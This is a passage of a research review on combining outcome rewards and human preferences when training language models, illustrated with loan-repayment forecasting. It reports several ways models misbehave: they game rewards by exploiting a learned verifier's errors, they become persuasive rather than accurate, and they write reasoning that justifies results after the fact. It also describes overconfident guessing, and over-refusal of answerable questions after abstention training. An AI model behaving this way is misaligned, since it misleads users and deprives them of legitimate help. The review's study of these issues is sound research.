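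A correct prediction about a loan can be weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was careful. Suppose half of all assessments are careful, and that careful ones are right 80% of the time and careless ones 60%. A correct prediction then raises the chance that the assessment was careful from 50% to only 57% (0.8 / 1.4). If careful work on a mathematics problem succeeds 95% of the time and careless work 5%, a correct answer raises the chance from 50% to 95%. Over thousands of loans, careful reasoning still receives more reward, so training on outcomes should eventually favour it. With a few hundred, chance can determine which habits training reinforces.

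Xu and colleagues also worry that rewarding a single outcome may teach a model to write reasoning that justifies the result rather than reasoning that the evidence supported at the time. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that training on single outcomes makes calibration worse in practice, even with a proper score. To fix this, they replace each outcome with the observed rate among similar cases, so a repaid loan might count as 0.7 instead of 1. They also stop the reward for the probability from altering the reasoning. They report that calibration was then as good as the market's. Single outcomes don't always harm calibration, which improved when Turtel and colleagues trained on them. Xu and colleagues also note that observed rates are noisy when the groups of similar cases are small.

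Another approach judges the steps as well as the result, so that the overlooked mortgage counts against the assessment even if the borrower repays. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, gives a reward of between 0.55 and 0.70 for a perfect process with the wrong verdict, and at least 1.00 when everything is right. Similarly, a sound assessment of a borrower who happened to default would keep part of its reward.

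The details of such rewards need checking. *SEVA* adds 0.15 times the model's confidence when the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times its confidence when it is wrong. The stated purpose is calibration, but the term encourages full confidence in any verdict that is right more than 40% of the time. For a verdict with a 70% chance of being right, for example, the average reward is 0.075 times the confidence, so it is highest when the model reports 100% confidence.

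Lee and colleagues propose having experts compare pairs of written reasoning, fitting a reward model to their choices and adding its score to the outcome reward. The experts' preferences would then cover the quality of the reasoning, which outcomes measure badly. The danger is that training with the reward model could make the language model more persuasive instead of more accurate, as Wen and colleagues found in their reading experiment. Lee and colleagues also propose asking the model about related events. A lender could have it forecast whether the applicant will still have the same job in six months. A model that was right about repayment by luck is unlikely to answer several such questions correctly too.

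### Knowing when not to answer

Sometimes the best answer is that the file is incomplete. In the earlier example, income separated applicants who repay 90% of the time from those who repay 50%. If income is missing, the right forecast is 70%. Asking for it would allow a better forecast, but a model rewarded only for its forecasts on the files it is given gets no reward for asking.

The usual 0-or-1 reward in mathematics is worse in this respect. Under it, a guess never scores lower than abstaining (declining to answer), as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out. The leading models tested in that paper typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, even when the instructions heavily penalised errors.

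In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) give the most direct evidence that this reward discourages abstention. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. Training cut the rate of refusing unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for instance ones missing a key number, and gave a reward of 1 for refusing these.

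| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on a 2023 competition, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The three larger models learned to refuse. The same kind of reward had produced both results, and the outcome depended on whether training included questions that a model should refuse. Similarly, correctness rewards reduced sycophancy only when the prompts contained pressure. The competition has only 40 problems, and accuracy on the four other mathematics tests fell by at most 5 points. Refusal also spread to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the unanswerable ones, but the tests included no answerable ones,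 so the model may have been refusing those as well.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested released models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kg when the dog's weight isn't stated. It also tracked Tülu 3 through its training stages. Abstention mostly improved through SFT and DPO, then declined after RLVR, but on questions with a missing detail it dropped sharply at SFT.

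Their best-known figure is that reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. This figure is weaker evidence about RLVR, because both reasoning models compared had learned by imitating other models' written reasoning. These models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Overall, the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but continued past that point. The researchers then rewarded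 the right response in training and penalised the extra reasoning. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, a far larger share than among most users' questions.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models abstain better. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect among Llama models, while *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tended to do better.

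A penalty for wrong answers gives the model a reason to abstain. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ). That is 50% for λ = 1 and 90% for λ = 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a small model on logic puzzles with such a penalty, and the model learned to abstain selectively. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that this reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards a model for identifying what is missing, which would help a lender more than a refusal alone.

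Training a model to abstain can make it decline too many answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned to abstain. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which one of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Trust-Align 7B changed similarly.

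A forecaster can also hedge by giving every applicant the average rate, and Xu and colleagues warn that some outcome-only training may encourage this. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested for it using claims about whether programs would produce the right outputs. Over twelve rounds of training on checked claims, calibration error fell, and the measure of how well the probabilities separated true claims from false ones rose from 0.051 to 0.101. The model had therefore not defaulted to giving every claim the average rate, though chance plays a much smaller part in a program's output than in whether a loan is repaid.

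### What repayment leaves unjudged

Developers who train on outcomes usually need human judgement as well, because outcomes don't capture everything a lender needs from a loan assessment. Two assessments may both give an applicant a 70% chance of repaying, one because the applicant's fixed-rate mortgage ends next year and the other for reasons unrelated to the risk. Scored on repayment alone, they do equally well. An accurate forecast for the full amount also doesn't show whether a smaller loan would be safer. Repayment records don't show whether a refusal was considerate, or how many good borrowers the lender should turn away to avoid one default.

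### One after the other, or in one reward

Open training recipes mostly apply the two signals in sequence. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes SFT as teaching the format of answers and the basis for following instructions. Preference training then shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and RLVR raises performance where a program can check the answer. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 follow this order.

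A later training stage can undo what an earlier one taught. Tülu 3, for example, lost some of its gains in abstention this way. Kirichenko and colleagues tested checkpoints from only one order of stages, so their result doesn't show whether putting preference training last would have preserved those gains.

Developers can also combine the signals in a single reward by using a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 0.50 for a correct answer, 0.15 each for the physical principle and the reasoning, 0.10 for the units and 0.08 for the format. Before penalties, a wrong answer that meets every other criterion earns 0.48, slightly less than a correct answer that meets none of them. For loans, experienced credit officers could write the criteria, such as mentioning every existing debt.

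The weights matter more in lending, because differences in the Brier score are small. When the true rate is 70%, forecasting 90% instead of 70% worsens the average score by only 0.04. A rubric reward of 0.05 for a clear recommendation could outweigh that if the judge rated a 90% forecast as clearer than a 70% one. To prevent this, the developer could have the model state its probability first, then apply the outcome reward only to the probability and the rubric only to the explanation that follows.

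A single label can combine human forecasts, such as a market price, with the outcome. Lee and colleagues describe how Halawi's team accepted any forecast within 15 percentage points of the market price in the direction of the actual result. If the market gave 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct. If it didn't happen, the range would be 45% to 60%. A forecast equal to the market price is therefore always accepted, and the outcome determines only whether the model may go above or below it.

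### A predictor and an explainer

Developers can also use the two signals to train separate models. A predictor trained on repayments would supply the 70% chance of repayment, and an assistant trained on preferences would explain it to the lender. If software inserts the number into the reply, the assistant can't raise it to please a hopeful lender, although it could still make the number sound better by calling the applicant "a strong 70%".

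Xu and colleagues describe several forecasting systems that divide the work like this: a specialised model produces the numbers and a language model handles text and context. The arrangement suits weather forecasting, where they found no language-model agent that matched the specialised systems at numerical prediction. They recommend holding the forecast fixed and judging the language model by what it adds, such as clearer warnings. When such a system fails, you can't tell from the final error alone whether the prediction, the explanation or the handover was at fault.

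The assistant may also invent reasons, because it has no information about how the predictor reached its number. A lender could give it some evidence by running the predictor again on altered files. If the probability rises from 70% to 82% when the missed payment is removed, the assistant can report that difference instead of guessing. Using one model for both jobs doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that many forecasts were largely settled before the model had written any reasoning.

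### Has anyone compared a combination with each signal alone?

No study described here trained three copies of one model, one on human preferences alone, one on realised outcomes alone and one on both, then tested all three on later events and on the quality of their answers. Some studies come close to doing part of this.

Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment compared an assistant trained on preferences combined with simulated consequences to one trained on preferences alone. It did not include an assistant trained on the consequences alone.

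*Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested a learned verifier, a model that estimates whether an answer is right, much as a reward model estimates what people prefer. Another system searched for answers that the verifier would score highly. When the verifier stayed fixed, the search began exploiting its errors within about 15 steps, and the true score stuck at 0.178. When checked outcomes kept correcting the verifier, the true score reached 0.297 and was still rising. With a verifier that could not be exploited, it reached 0.869. Correction by outcomes therefore made the learned verifier more useful, but still far less reliable than one that could not be exploited. The experiment did not use human preferences, so it supports only half of the case for combining the two signals.

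Checking 150 answers that the verifier currently favoured improved it more than checking 1,500 random ones. A lender gets labels of this kind automatically, because it approves the applicants its model favours and sees whether they repay. Those labels show which borrowers the model overrates, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.
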